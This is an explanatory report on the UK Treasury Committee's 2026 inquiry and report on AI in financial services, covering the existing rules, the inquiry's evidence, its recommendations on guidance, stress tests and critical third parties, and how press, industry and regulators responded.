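# The UK Treasury Committee's 2026 report on AI in financial services, its conclusions and its reception

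## How the UK regulated AI in finance before the report, and how the inquiry ran

The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. The committee concluded that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and HM Treasury, which are responsible for British finance, were taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and that this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It recommended guidance for firms, AI-specific stress tests and closer oversight of the technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. All three authorities rejected the "wait-and-see" description. Britain then had no AI statute and no financial rules written for AI, so the dispute was largely about whether older, general rules were enough and whether firms knew how to apply them.

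### The committee and the three authorities

Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs that examine the work of government. Each department has one, with up to 11 members who choose their own subjects, gather written and oral evidence and report to the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. The Treasury Committee scrutinises HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. The government normally replies to a report within two months, and a body outside government, such as the Bank, may send its own reply. Committee recommendations are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the Treasury Committee has "no legislative force" but credits it with forcing the regulators to respond. The committee's influence comes from publicity, because witnesses answer in public and ministers who refuse a recommendation normally have to explain why in writing.

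The FCA supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. It has three operational objectives (consumer protection, market integrity and competition) and a secondary objective to help the competitiveness and growth of the UK economy. Within the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) monitors risks to the financial system as a whole and can issue directions and recommendations. A large bank that uses AI to score borrowers therefore answers to the PRA for the risk to the bank and to the FCA for the effect on borrowers.

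HM Treasury prepares financial legislation but does not supervise firms. This legislation includes the law that sets the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need FCA authorisation from those that do not. The Chancellor also sets the FPC's remit. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the latest remit, from November 2024, recognised the economic opportunities of emerging technology. The Treasury was therefore promoting AI in finance as well as helping to contain its risks.

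### The rules that already covered AI

The FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024 is the fullest official account of how existing rules apply to AI. The FCA's starting point was that its rules "do not usually mandate or prohibit specific technologies". A lender is therefore responsible for a bad decision whether an employee or an AI system made it.

The Consumer Duty is the broadest of these rules. Since July 2023 it has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers by acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers to pursue their financial objectives. The FCA gives the example of risk assessment, where AI may give some customers better terms and shut others out of the market. It says an insurer whose pricing model amplifies bias, for example, might not be acting in good faith towards the group that fares worse, unless the insurer can justify the difference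 objectively. The Update gives no example of a sufficient justification. A customer who loses out can complain to the firm and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award redress. Data protection law and the Equality Act 2010 also apply, though other regulators enforce them.

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally accountable for the parts of a firm they run. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively. In banks, insurers and the larger firms that only the FCA regulates, a senior manager must be responsible for every activity, including any AI used in it. If a bank's automated system rejected creditworthy applicants, the executive in charge of lending might have to show what steps they had taken to control the system.

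In 2022 the FCA and the Bank asked whether firms should appoint a senior manager specifically for AI. Respondents thought the existing structure was sufficient, and the regulators did not create the post. Addleshaw Goddard points out that relying on the existing structure is difficult in practice, because several people may approve, introduce and monitor a tool, and a firm first has to work out which of them is answerable. It is also unclear what "reasonable steps" are for an executive who cannot inspect a supplier's model.

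The PRA published its model risk principles in May 2023 and brought them into force a year later. They apply to banks and building societies with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, but not to insurers. Model risk is the danger of loss or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. The five principles require a bank to identify its models and grade them by risk, govern them from the board down, develop and use them to a proper standard, validate them independently, and limit the damage when they perform badly. For instance, a bank that assesses mortgage applicants with machine learning has to list the model in an inventory and have people who did not build it check that it works. The PRA wrote the principles for models of every kind, but they come closest of the existing rules to instructions for handling an AI system.

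### How the critical third parties regime works

These rules bind the financial firm, not its suppliers. Dozens of banks may rent computing power from one cloud company, and each can negotiate only its own contract. Parliament addressed this in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets HM Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA issued the detailed rules in November 2024, which took effect on 1 January 2025.

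The regulators first study which suppliers firms rely on and recommend candidates to the Treasury. The Treasury then considers how essential the services are and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It must consult the regulators and give the supplier a chance to object before it decides. If the Treasury designates the supplier, only its services to the financial sector come under oversight. The supplier must then map what those services depend on, manage cyber and supply-chain risks, test whether it could keep operating through severe disruption, and report serious incidents.

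The regulators can demand information from a designated supplier, commission an expert review, investigate and give directions. They can also censure it publicly and, as a last resort, restrict or forbid its services to financial firms, but they cannot fine it. A ban would hurt the banks that depend on the supplier, so the powers to gather information and give directions probably matter most day to day.

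Nothing in the regime is specific to AI, but the FCA noted in 2024 that the regime was broad enough to cover the dangers of many firms using a common AI model, such as biased data, and that AI providers could come within it if the Treasury designated them. The Treasury designated no one during the inquiry. Financial Institutions News' *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties* reports that ministers first gave a timeframe in November 2025, when the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, Lucy Rigby, told MPs to expect designations within a year. She added that the regulators had to make their recommendations first. The first designations came in July 2026.

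### Why there was no AI law

The previous Conservative government set the policy of relying on existing rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* (2026) traces it to a policy paper of July 2022 and a white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers proposed that existing regulators apply five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. They did not put the principles into statute.

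In February 2024 ministers confirmed this pro-innovation approach and asked regulators to set out their plans by the end of April. They accepted that legislation would eventually be needed, as TLT's *How is the FCA planning to regulate AI* notes, but preferred for the time being to let each regulator tailor its measures to its sector. The FCA published its Update on 22 April, and the Bank and the PRA wrote to ministers the same day. In both responses, the regulators matched the five principles to their existing rules and found the framework broadly sufficient.

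The FCA argued that existing rules can deal with many of the risks of AI because those risks are not unique to AI. It also said that rules about outcomes hold up better than detailed prescriptions when technology changes, and that the law obliges it to weigh the burden of any new rule against the expected benefit. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, later emphasised how fast the technology changes. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) quotes him as saying in December 2025 that it changes "every three to six months", and that the FCA would step in over "egregious failures that are not dealt with".

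Industry had encouraged this course. According to Latham & Watkins, respondents to the regulators' October 2022 consultation on AI saw no use in a regulatory definition of AI or in AI-specific obligations. The regulated firms would have borne the cost of such obligations, so their opposition is weak evidence that consumers did not need them. Respondents did ask for regularly updated guidance and examples of best practice, which regulators could provide without making new rules. This was close to what the Treasury Committee would recommend in 2026.

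Labour came to power in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill to do this by the time the committee reported. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, an independent report whose recommendations ministers took up, dealt mainly with investment and adoption. Latham & Watkins note that Labour never formally endorsed the 2023 white paper, though the plan and the government's response to it indicate support for leaving AI regulation to the regulators. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, classes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses and sets detailed obligations for them. A private member's bill in the House of Lords would have created a dedicated British AI regulator, but it was not government policy.

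The FCA repeated its position on a web page while the committee was still taking evidence. It wrote that it did "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI" and thought this was the best way to support growth and competitiveness. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes new webpage on its approach to AI* (2025) dates the page to 9 September 2025.

### The survey behind the 75% figure

Most accounts of the inquiry begin with the statistic that three quarters of financial firms use AI. It comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey the Bank ran jointly with the FCA and published on 21 November 2024. Of the firms that responded, 75% were using AI and a further 10% planned to within three years, compared with 58% and 14% in 2022. The committee wrote "some 75%", but SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) and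 Jones's *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* (2026) give the figure as "more than 75%", which the survey does not support.

The 118 firms in the sample included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The other 31 were lenders, asset managers, payment companies and market operators. The percentage describes these respondents and may not hold for the tens of thousands of smaller firms that the FCA regulates. Use varied by sector, from 95% of insurers to 57% of the group that includes payment firms and exchanges. Firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low importance and 16% as high importance, and only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

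The findings on suppliers bear more directly on the committee's argument. Outside companies had done most of the development or deployment for a third of AI uses, against 17% in 2022. The survey also asked firms to name their top three providers of cloud services, models and data:

| Type of provider | Share of the three most-named, 2024 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 73% | somewhat lower |
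| AI models | 44% | up from 18% |
| Data | 33% | up from 25% |

These figures are shares of the names firms listed, not of spending or computing power, so they only roughly indicate how much would stop working if one provider failed. Even so, the figure for models rose steeply. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, which the Bank of England attributed largely to third-party models. Respondents expected dependence on critical suppliers to grow faster than any other systemic risk over the following three years.

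Another result complicates the case for more guidance. Only 13% of firms cited lack of clarity about the Consumer Duty as a constraint on their use of AI, while 23% cited the burden it imposed. But firms can misjudge how well they understand a rule, and the question was about obstacles to adoption, not customer safety.

### The inquiry, February to November 2025

The committee launched its inquiry on 3 February 2025. Its chair, the Labour MP Dame Meg Hillier, said it was "critically important" for the City to capitalise on AI, but added a caution, according to MLex's *Use of AI by UK banks, pensions comes under parliamentary scrutiny* (2025). Norton Rose Fulbright's *Call for evidence on potential impacts of artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises the call for evidence, which ran until 17 March and covered present and future uses of AI, productivity, financial stability and consumer protection.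 Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports 84 written submissions.

The MPs then held four public sessions and asked 13 witnesses 280 questions. The transcript of 7 May in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) lists three industry representatives: Jana Mackintosh of UK Finance, the banking trade body, David Otudeko of the Association of British Insurers, and Amandeep Luther of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe. On 24 June the committee heard three academics. Sandra Wachter of Oxford works on technology and regulation, Galina Andreeva of Edinburgh on credit scoring, and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge on machine learning.

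On 17 September, before the autumn sessions, Hillier (2025, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*) wrote on the committee's behalf to Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. She asked all six how they prepared for outages, what contact they had had with the Bank and the FCA, and how designation as a critical third party would affect them. She also asked all except Amazon how they checked their models' outputs, avoided bias and dealt with the risk that AI-driven trading could spread market turmoil.

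The trade publication Vixio covered the exercise under the title *Treasury Committee Questions For Big Tech Unlikely To Herald New Rules* (2025). The committee published the companies' answers on 9 October. Financial Institutions News reports that the companies described their resilience arrangements and, in most cases, their business with financial firms, while Meta said it had no specific strategy for the sector.

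On 15 October the Treasury Committee questioned Jessica Rusu and David Geale of the FCA, Tom Mutton of the Bank and Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC. Five days later an outage at Amazon Web Services disrupted several British banks, and Hillier wrote to Rigby the same day to ask why the Treasury had not designated the company. Rigby gave evidence at the final session on 4 November, alongside two Treasury officials, James Fairburn and Catherine McCloskey. No AI company or consumer group gave oral evidence at any of the four sessions. The Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025), the official list of the inquiry's papers, shows one more exchange of letters between Hillier and Rigby, ending on 13 November, followed by the report.

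## What the report concluded and recommended in January 2026

The Treasury Committee agreed its 24-paragraph report on 14 January 2026, and the minutes record no vote against it. The committee published the report online just after midnight on 20 January, although the printed text is dated 22 January.

The committee first acknowledged that AI can benefit consumers, then accused the authorities of exposing consumers and the financial system to "potentially serious harm" through a "wait-and-see approach". That accusation is easier to support than a claim that serious harm had already happened. The MPs listed seven risks in support, four to consumers and three to financial stability, but mostly without estimating how likely or costly each one was.

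### The risks to consumers

One of the committee's concerns was that decisions about credit and insurance can be opaque. A lender may feed many details about an applicant into a model that no one can fully explain. If the model rejects the applicant, the lender may be unable to say why, and the applicant cannot tell whether there was a mistake to challenge. The committee drew on Sandra Wachter, an academic who gave evidence to it in June 2025. In October the Labour MP John Grady put to the regulators her view that even the people who build such a system do not fully know what goes on inside it. Jonathan Hall of the FPC agreed, but said that firms need near-complete understanding only where a mistake would be serious.

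A model can also learn bias from its data. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the Treasury Committee the example of a model that predicts how well chief executives will perform and learns from ten of them, nine of whom are men. She said data scientists can add synthetic records to correct the imbalance and can test the model by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Such a test could reveal that a lender's refusals fall unfairly on one group, but it would not necessarily explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

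The committee also feared that AI would exclude disadvantaged customers. Insurance spreads costs across people whose individual risks the insurer cannot see precisely. As insurers learn more about each customer, they can match prices more closely to individual risk, and those who seem high-risk may pay more or find no cover. The Liberal Democrat MP Bobby Dean imagined a life insurance premium rising because the customer had walked too little the month before. Rusu pointed out that extra data can also help people. Someone who might once have been refused credit because their postcode has a high crime rate can now show a lender that they have a well-paid job and good financial habits.

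David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, said that an FCA research note on insurance had found no evidence of systemic bias, and that the regulator would probably examine AI in insurers' pricing during 2026. But he accepted that better data might put some communities at risk of exclusion. He called that a social policy question, because the FCA cannot force insurers to insure or lenders to lend. Customers could therefore lose access to cover even if every insurer followed the rules.

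General-purpose chatbots pose another risk, because someone who follows a chatbot's bad suggestion does not have the protections that come with regulated advice. The Labour MP Jim Dickson told the Economic Secretary, Lucy Rigby, that people were using ChatGPT for financial advice that a firm would need FCA authorisation to give. Rigby said that only 9% of people take financial advice, which helps explain the appeal. She told the Treasury Committee that the FCA was looking at the issue. Her official Catherine McCloskey said that "step one" was to make people aware of the difference between chatbot suggestions and regulated advice, and that authorised firms might build their own advice tools, which would be regulated.

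The last consumer risk was fraud. Rusu described a deepfake, a convincing AI-made imitation, of the consumer champion Martin Lewis recommending a cryptocurrency scheme. She said the FCA reports such material to the large technology companies, some of which respond better than others. AI also helps to catch criminals, and Rigby cited an HSBC pilot with Google to detect financial crime and Mastercard's use of AI against payment scams. None of the witnesses at the two autumn sessions estimated whether criminals or banks were gaining more from AI.

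### The risks to the financial system

AI helps attackers send more phishing messages, more quickly, and make them more convincing. A successful attack on a major bank could stop payments or damage confidence in other banks. Rusu accepted that AI increased the speed, volume and sophistication of attacks, but she did not see "a massive step change" in security technology at that point, since defenders had used machine learning for years.

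The committee also worried about dependence on a few American technology companies. If many banks rent computing power or models from the same supplier, one fault can interrupt them all. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England said that AI models, data and cloud services tend to come as a package, so regulators have to consider them together. Geale told the MPs that third parties had caused about 38% of recent outages. Hall said firms may not fix the problem by themselves, because each chooses the arrangement that suits it best and the combined result may be worse for the system. Dean was troubled that the suppliers were American, given the unpredictability of US politics, but Mutton thought their importance to UK financial stability mattered more than their location.

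The third danger was herding in AI-driven trading. Hall said this could begin when one model values assets better than its rivals. Traders who use it make more money, and those who don't lose business. Prices become more accurate, but more and more of the market relies on one kind of model. When something unexpected happens, its users hold similar positions and try to sell together, which drives prices down further. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998. He said the fund failed because it had taken on far too much risk to survive while prices moved away from fair value, not because its model had become wrong.

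Hall also described a model with a hidden flaw that emerges only when market conditions change. A firm can look for such a flaw and install an off switch. Concentration is harder to address because it depends on what everyone else is using, and Hall said even the authorities found it hard to monitor. But he called these scenarios hypothetical. The FPC's view was that the AI already adopted by firms did not pose a systemic risk, and Hall considered high share valuations a more imminent danger than AI use.

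### From the evidence to "wait-and-see"

The committee never defined "wait-and-see". A fair reading is that the authorities were watching AI under rules written for other purposes and would take new measures only if those rules proved inadequate. They were not ignoring AI, since they surveyed firms, ran a consortium with industry and questioned large companies about their plans.

The MPs quoted Rusu's view that existing rules gave the FCA "enough regulatory bite". They also relied on a remark by Mutton, but changed its meaning. Hillier had asked how supervisors would notice a rogue piece of data inside a model. Mutton replied that regulators could not put all the emphasis on prevention and detection, and that they needed good frameworks and clear accountability. He added that they had to deal with the impact of situations "when they occur". In the transcript, he introduces this last point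 with "Also". The committee's quotation has "instead", which makes it sound as if the Bank would not try to prevent problems and would only deal with them after they happened. Mutton then recommended a balance between prevention, detection and remedy.

Rigby, the minister responsible, gave better support for the verdict in an answer that the committee did not quote. Grady asked whether she agreed that the Bank and the FCA were monitoring AI for now and would step in if something went wrong. "Yes, we do," she said, before defending the existing rules as flexible and based on outcomes. Her department later rejected a very similar description.

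Geale was not aware of any case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management arrangements for AI were inadequate, or of any completed enforcement action over transparency under the Consumer Duty. He stressed that enforcement is only part of supervision, and said the FCA had pressed firms to explain their savings accounts better and had seen customers move to better rates without a formal penalty. The hearing did not establish whether the lack of AI cases meant that firms were behaving cautiously, as Geale believed, or that the FCA was missing problems.

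The FCA answered the charge of passivity mainly by pointing to its testing programmes. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms synthetic data and Nvidia's AI software to try out early ideas. AI Live Testing is for firms with more developed products. Rusu described one firm that wanted to turn a typed chatbot into a spoken one and would have to make sure the chatbot declined to give personal advice. She said the programmes gave the FCA "line of sight to where the risks are".

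The Sandbox and Live Testing are small, however. By October 2025 more than 132 firms had applied to the Sandbox and about 50 to Live Testing, and Rusu said the FCA had accepted around 30% of applicants to its innovation services over the previous four years. At that rate about 55 firms would take part, out of the roughly 50,000 that the FCA regulates. Participants also volunteer and must pass a quality test, so they are probably better prepared than most firms. Rusu planned to publish the results so that other firms could learn from them, but this would not show the FCA what those firms were doing.

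### Who answers for a model nobody can explain?

Innovate Finance, the trade body for financial technology companies, told the inquiry that AI is hard to reconcile with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, because executives struggle to control a risk when no one can explain how the model reaches its answers. Geale disagreed, telling the MPs that "I did not understand it" is not a defence, because a manager can decide what a product should achieve, measure the results and act if they are wrong. He saw no need for a new senior manager post for AI. He also cited the FCA's earlier enforcement action against a high-cost short-term lender that did not adequately understand its own algorithm.

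The committee gave the example of an AI system that wrongly refuses credit to someone in urgent need. An applicant who has to pay for an essential repair this week could complain to the lender and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If enough people complain, the FCA may notice a pattern and ask the lender what the system was meant to do, what it did and what controls were in place. This might lead to compensation and a better system, but the applicant probably wouldn't get the loan in time. Geale's method works well for finding a lender that treats many customers badly, but less well for protecting the first few customers affected.

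The same example shows what Geale and Innovate Finance disagreed about. The executive in charge of lending might say that a supplier built the model, that the lender tested it and that the overall results looked sound. Geale is right that ignorance would not excuse them. But the executive would still want to know how much testing was enough, and whether good average results would count as reasonable steps if the model failed one kind of applicant. Geale established that someone is accountable but did not explain what that person has to do. The committee asked for guidance on this, and that request is the best-supported part of the report.

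### The Amazon Web Services outage

The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 illustrated the concern about suppliers. It began just before 8am UK time with a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia, according to Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office*. Gerace (2025) reported in *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage* that it disrupted more than 1,000 companies worldwide, including Lloyds, Halifax and the Bank of Scotland. Ministers later confirmed in a written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025), that it had also affected HM Revenue and Customs, the Home Office and two other public bodies.

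Lord Leong told the House of Lords the next day that Amazon had traced the initial problem to the configuration of its domain name system, which directs internet traffic to the right computers. He said there was no evidence of malicious activity, according to Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services Debate* (2025). The Treasury nevertheless began its statement to Computer Weekly with the threat from cyber attackers and did not directly answer the publication's questions about designation.

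The outage was a cloud failure and did not involve a faulty AI model. It supported the committee's case because, as Mutton had said, cloud and AI services come bundled together, so an AI tool running on a failed cloud service would fail too. But it did not prove that designating Amazon would have kept the banks online. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Computer Weekly that Lloyds must have depended in some way on the Virginia site, through its own design choices or through software it bought. Amazon has had data centres in Britain since 2016. A regulator that examined only Amazon could miss a weakness in how its customers had set up their systems.

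Hillier wrote to Rigby on the day of the outage, asking why there had been no designations and how soon the Treasury would make them. She also asked whether Rigby was concerned that key parts of Britain's computing infrastructure were abroad. Rigby confirmed in her reply on 29 October that there had been no designations. At the hearing on 4 November, Dean complained that the Treasury had not acted even though Amazon and Google Cloud had told the committee they expected to be designated. Rigby's official James Fairburn said the process would take about six months once the Treasury began engaging with a supplier, but that the regulators first had to recommend that supplier.

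Later in the session, Hillier returned to this point and said she had been advised that nothing in the Act stopped the Treasury from starting the process itself, so long as it consulted the regulators. Fairburn replied, "We should check." Hillier asked for a written answer and sent a follow-up letter, which the Treasury Committee lists under 4 November and the report dates to 6 November. Rigby responded on 13 November. The exchange exposed a practical weakness in the regime, because ten months after it took effect, the officials running it could not say with confidence who could start the process. The first designations, in July 2026, covered Amazon Web Services and three other cloud providers, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

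### The three recommendations

The law firm Linklaters summarises the recommendations in terms close to these:

| What the committee recommended | Addressed to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive and practical guidance on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to firms' use of AI | FCA | End of 2026 |
| AI-specific stress tests to help firms prepare for market shocks driven by AI | Bank of England and FCA | None |
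| Designation of major AI and cloud providers under the critical third parties regime | HM Treasury | End of 2026 |

The guidance would help most with opaque decisions and accountability, because existing rules cover both but it is uncertain how they apply. Rigby had told the committee that some in the industry wanted more specific guidance on particular uses of AI. But Linklaters argued that new standards would overlap with extensive existing ones, and that firms would in effect have to treat any AI guidelines as rules. These are fair objections to badly written guidance, but they are less persuasive against worked examples of how the present rules apply, which could save each firm from guessing.

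The case for stress tests came largely from Hall. Grady asked whether the authorities had planned for a market crash driven by AI. Hall replied that the Bank had run a system-wide exercise on how shocks spread across the whole market. It had not involved AI, but he said an AI scenario could be "pretty valuable" in future. He also mentioned adversarial tests, in which a firm uses AI to search for conditions that make its own model fail, and a separate exercise on recovery from cyber and operational failures. The committee's reference to market shocks fits the system-wide exercise best. Hall had spoken of using such scenarios as the risks evolved, whereas the MPs wanted the authorities to run them. The MPs set no deadline, so the Bank and the FCA could agree with the idea and still postpone it.

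The committee's deadline for designation was firm but not especially demanding. Rigby, the minister, had already said she expected the Treasury to designate at least one supplier by November 2026, slightly earlier than the committee required. The committee's recommendation went further than her forecast by naming AI providers as well as cloud companies. This mattered because a large cloud company is an obvious candidate, while the regulators would need separate evidence that a particular AI model was critical to British finance.

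The recommendations did not closely match the risks the committee had listed. It proposed nothing specific on the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, advice from chatbots or fraud. Guidance on the Consumer Duty might help an insurer avoid unfair discrimination, but it would not oblige the insurer to cover someone whose risk was in fact high. Guidance for authorised firms also does not bind the developer of a general-purpose chatbot outside the regulatory perimeter. Geale had said that decisions about exclusion might belong to government, and the committee could have asked ministers to make them.

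The MPs also did not call for an AI law, though they had explored the idea. Hillier asked the six technology companies how the Lords bill proposing a dedicated AI regulator would affect them. The government had promised a consultation on AI legislation, but Rigby told the committee in November that she did not know when it would begin. The committee instead asked the three authorities to explain their existing rules, test for AI shocks and use a power that Parliament had already given them. Its language was severe, but it accepted the basic design of Britain's approach and objected to how slowly the authorities were putting it into practice.

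## How the press, industry and the three authorities responded, January to April 2026

Press coverage began on the day of publication, 20 January 2026, and outlets emphasised different recommendations. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) led with the stress tests, then covered the guidance for firms. It mentioned finance's dependence on a few American technology companies but left out the call for HM Treasury to designate them as critical third parties. The article therefore covered the complaint against the Bank of England and the FCA but very little of the one against the Treasury. Law360's *Lax AI Policy In UK Finance Sector Risks Harm, MPs Warn*, written for lawyers, concentrated on the lack of clear guidance, while City AM's *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks* gave more room to the Treasury's delay.

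Press reports changed some details. The committee wrote that the authorities "are exposing" consumers to potentially serious harm, but the Press Association story, which LBC published as *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*, said their approach "may risk exposing" people. Reuters wrote that about three quarters of firms use AI "across core functions", although firms in the Bank's 2024 survey had rated only 16% of their AI uses as highly important. City AM described the Amazon Web Services failure as "cyber chaos", which suggests an attack, though there was no evidence of one.

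The committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, said she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident. In a City AM article the same day, *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks*, she argued that firms had moved beyond using AI for paperwork and were now using it to lead people towards financial decisions. She also wanted stress tests to show whether firms could withstand "a widespread AI outage", whereas the committee had asked for tests of market shocks driven by AI. An outage test checks whether a bank can keep making payments when a supplier fails, while a market test checks who would sell and how far prices would fall. Because Hillier described the tests in two ways, the Bank could more easily answer with a mixture of exercises.

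All three authorities issued statements that day, but none accepted or rejected any recommendation. The Bank said it had "already taken active steps", including publishing a risk assessment and warning about a sharp fall in the price of AI-related assets. The FCA pointed to its AI Lab, where firms can test their systems. The Treasury said "we will not wait around" and cited the appointment of an AI champion for financial services. It had appointed two: Harriet Rees, group chief information officer at Starling Bank, and Rohit Dhawan, head of AI and advanced analytics at Lloyds Banking Group. They were to report to the Economic Secretary, Lucy Rigby, on how to speed up safe adoption and remove barriers to it. This was a reasonable role for two bank executives, but it did not address the committee's complaint about supervision.

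### Who wanted guidance, and who feared new rules

TISA, a trade body for savings and investment firms, supported the committee strongly. Its policy executive, Phil Turnpenny, backed all three recommendations and said that misleading advice from chatbots had been a key concern in TISA's own evidence (Simon, 2026, *TSC criticises regulators for laissez-faire approach to AI*). In the trade publication Financial Reporter, Jones quoted Phil Cotter, chief executive of SmartSearch, calling for regulatory clarity, explainable AI and human oversight. SmartSearch sells compliance software, so it would probably benefit if regulators asked firms for more evidence of compliance.

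The Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, welcomed the report but thought good governance could deal with the risks "without the need for AI-specific regulation". Its policy director, Matthew Connell, pointed to the government's five principles and to FCA rules that already require firms to take reasonable care over their systems and controls. He went further than the committee on chatbots, wanting the FCA to act against companies that promote AI-generated guidance as advice and to work with professional bodies on ways to measure how well AI advice tools perform. Advisers compete with free chatbots, so they have a commercial interest in such action.

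The banking trade body UK Finance had set out its position in April 2025, while the inquiry was taking evidence. McCahon (2025), in *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence on AI*, supported Britain's "innovation-focused approach", which he described as "based around guidance and outcomes, and led by existing authorities". This position endorsed existing policy but was compatible with asking for more guidance.

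Others had told the inquiry that the existing rules were holding firms back. The Stack, a technology news site, reported Innovate Finance's complaint about unexplainable models alongside evidence from the law firm Burges Salmon, which said the regulatory environment "may limit braver adoption" until overlaps and inconsistencies between rules were resolved. Neither these bodies nor the committee were asking for an AI law. They disagreed about whether firms needed the FCA to explain the existing rules.

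None of the articles from Reuters, the Press Association, City AM, The Stack, Financial Reporter and Corporate Adviser quoted a consumer group, although four of the committee's seven risks fell on consumers. Their information about risks to borrowers and policyholders came mostly from MPs and from companies that sell to these customers.

Law firms focused more on what their clients should do. Linklaters credited the existing approach with allowing rapid adoption, and advised firms to build AI compliance into their current frameworks whether or not more guidance was coming. At RPC, Mitton and Smith suggested that firms match each use of AI to the outcome it produces for customers, update their model governance, keep evidence that their controls work, and write safeguards into supplier contracts. They also noted that European supervisors had named 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, when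 Britain had named none. This supported the committee's case by showing that regulators could complete the designation process.

HFW, another law firm, defended the existing rules, arguing that the Consumer Duty and the FCA's product governance rules still apply if an AI system designs products that shut out disadvantaged customers. The FCA could use those rules against a badly designed product, but it cannot force insurers to offer cover, as its own David Geale had told the MPs.

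### The pull of growth policy

Eight days after the committee reported, the science secretary, Liz Kendall, and the business secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to 19 regulators, including the FCA, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year. Their priorities differed from the committee's. Kendall and Kyle (2026) wrote in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* that economic growth was "a top priority for the government". The letter was not a reply to the committee. The junior science minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March that it was part of the anniversary of the government's AI action plan.

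The ministers asked regulators to act proportionately, remove "unnecessary barriers" and produce their plans by May 2026, according to UKTN (2026). The plans were to cover test environments, the use of regulators' anonymised data to develop AI, and guidance on how existing rules apply. The committee wanted much the same guidance, but to protect consumers rather than to encourage adoption, which was the ministers' aim.

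In the annual reports, by contrast, each regulator had to describe how its approach had "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI". If the FCA stopped a lender from using an unfair model, it would be doing its job but would have little to report as innovation or growth. Ministers also publicly stressed the benefits of AI. Livermore (2026), in *Financial Services*, called safe AI adoption in finance "a major strategic opportunity", and Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, said Britain was "in a race for the future".

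The Bank replied to both the ministers and the committee on 1 April. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, and Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, signed the letter to ministers (Breeden and Woods, 2026). According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the PRA would put its yearly updates into its existing Business Plan and Annual Report, and the Bank would introduce any new guardrails in a measured way. A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) lists closer supervision of AI among the plans in that letter. Breeden cited the same supervisory work to the committee as evidence that the Bank was not waiting.

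Firms had encouraged the Bank to keep its approach. Late in 2025 it held three roundtables to find out what was constraining AI adoption: one with challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one with the biggest international banks, and one with insurers. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told the committee that participants supported the PRA's framework but thought risk management would have to evolve as firms adopted more complex AI. Their support suggests that the PRA's rules were not a serious obstacle. But the participants worked for firms that would pay for any extra rules, and their support is weak evidence about whether customers were safe, which is mainly the FCA's concern.

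### The Bank's reply to the committee

The Treasury Committee published the three formal replies on 16 April as HC 1791, nearly three months after its report. Wiles reported in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* that all three authorities rejected the "wait-and-see" label. Breeden wrote that the Bank had "invested heavily" in analysing current and future risks.

Some of the work she listed concerned individual firms. The PRA had made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, so its supervisors would question firms about it. It also planned to build on its model risk principles, which it had discussed with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms in October 2025. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had published a model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms. The group had also written two scenarios in which attackers use new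 AI technology, so that firms could test their defences.

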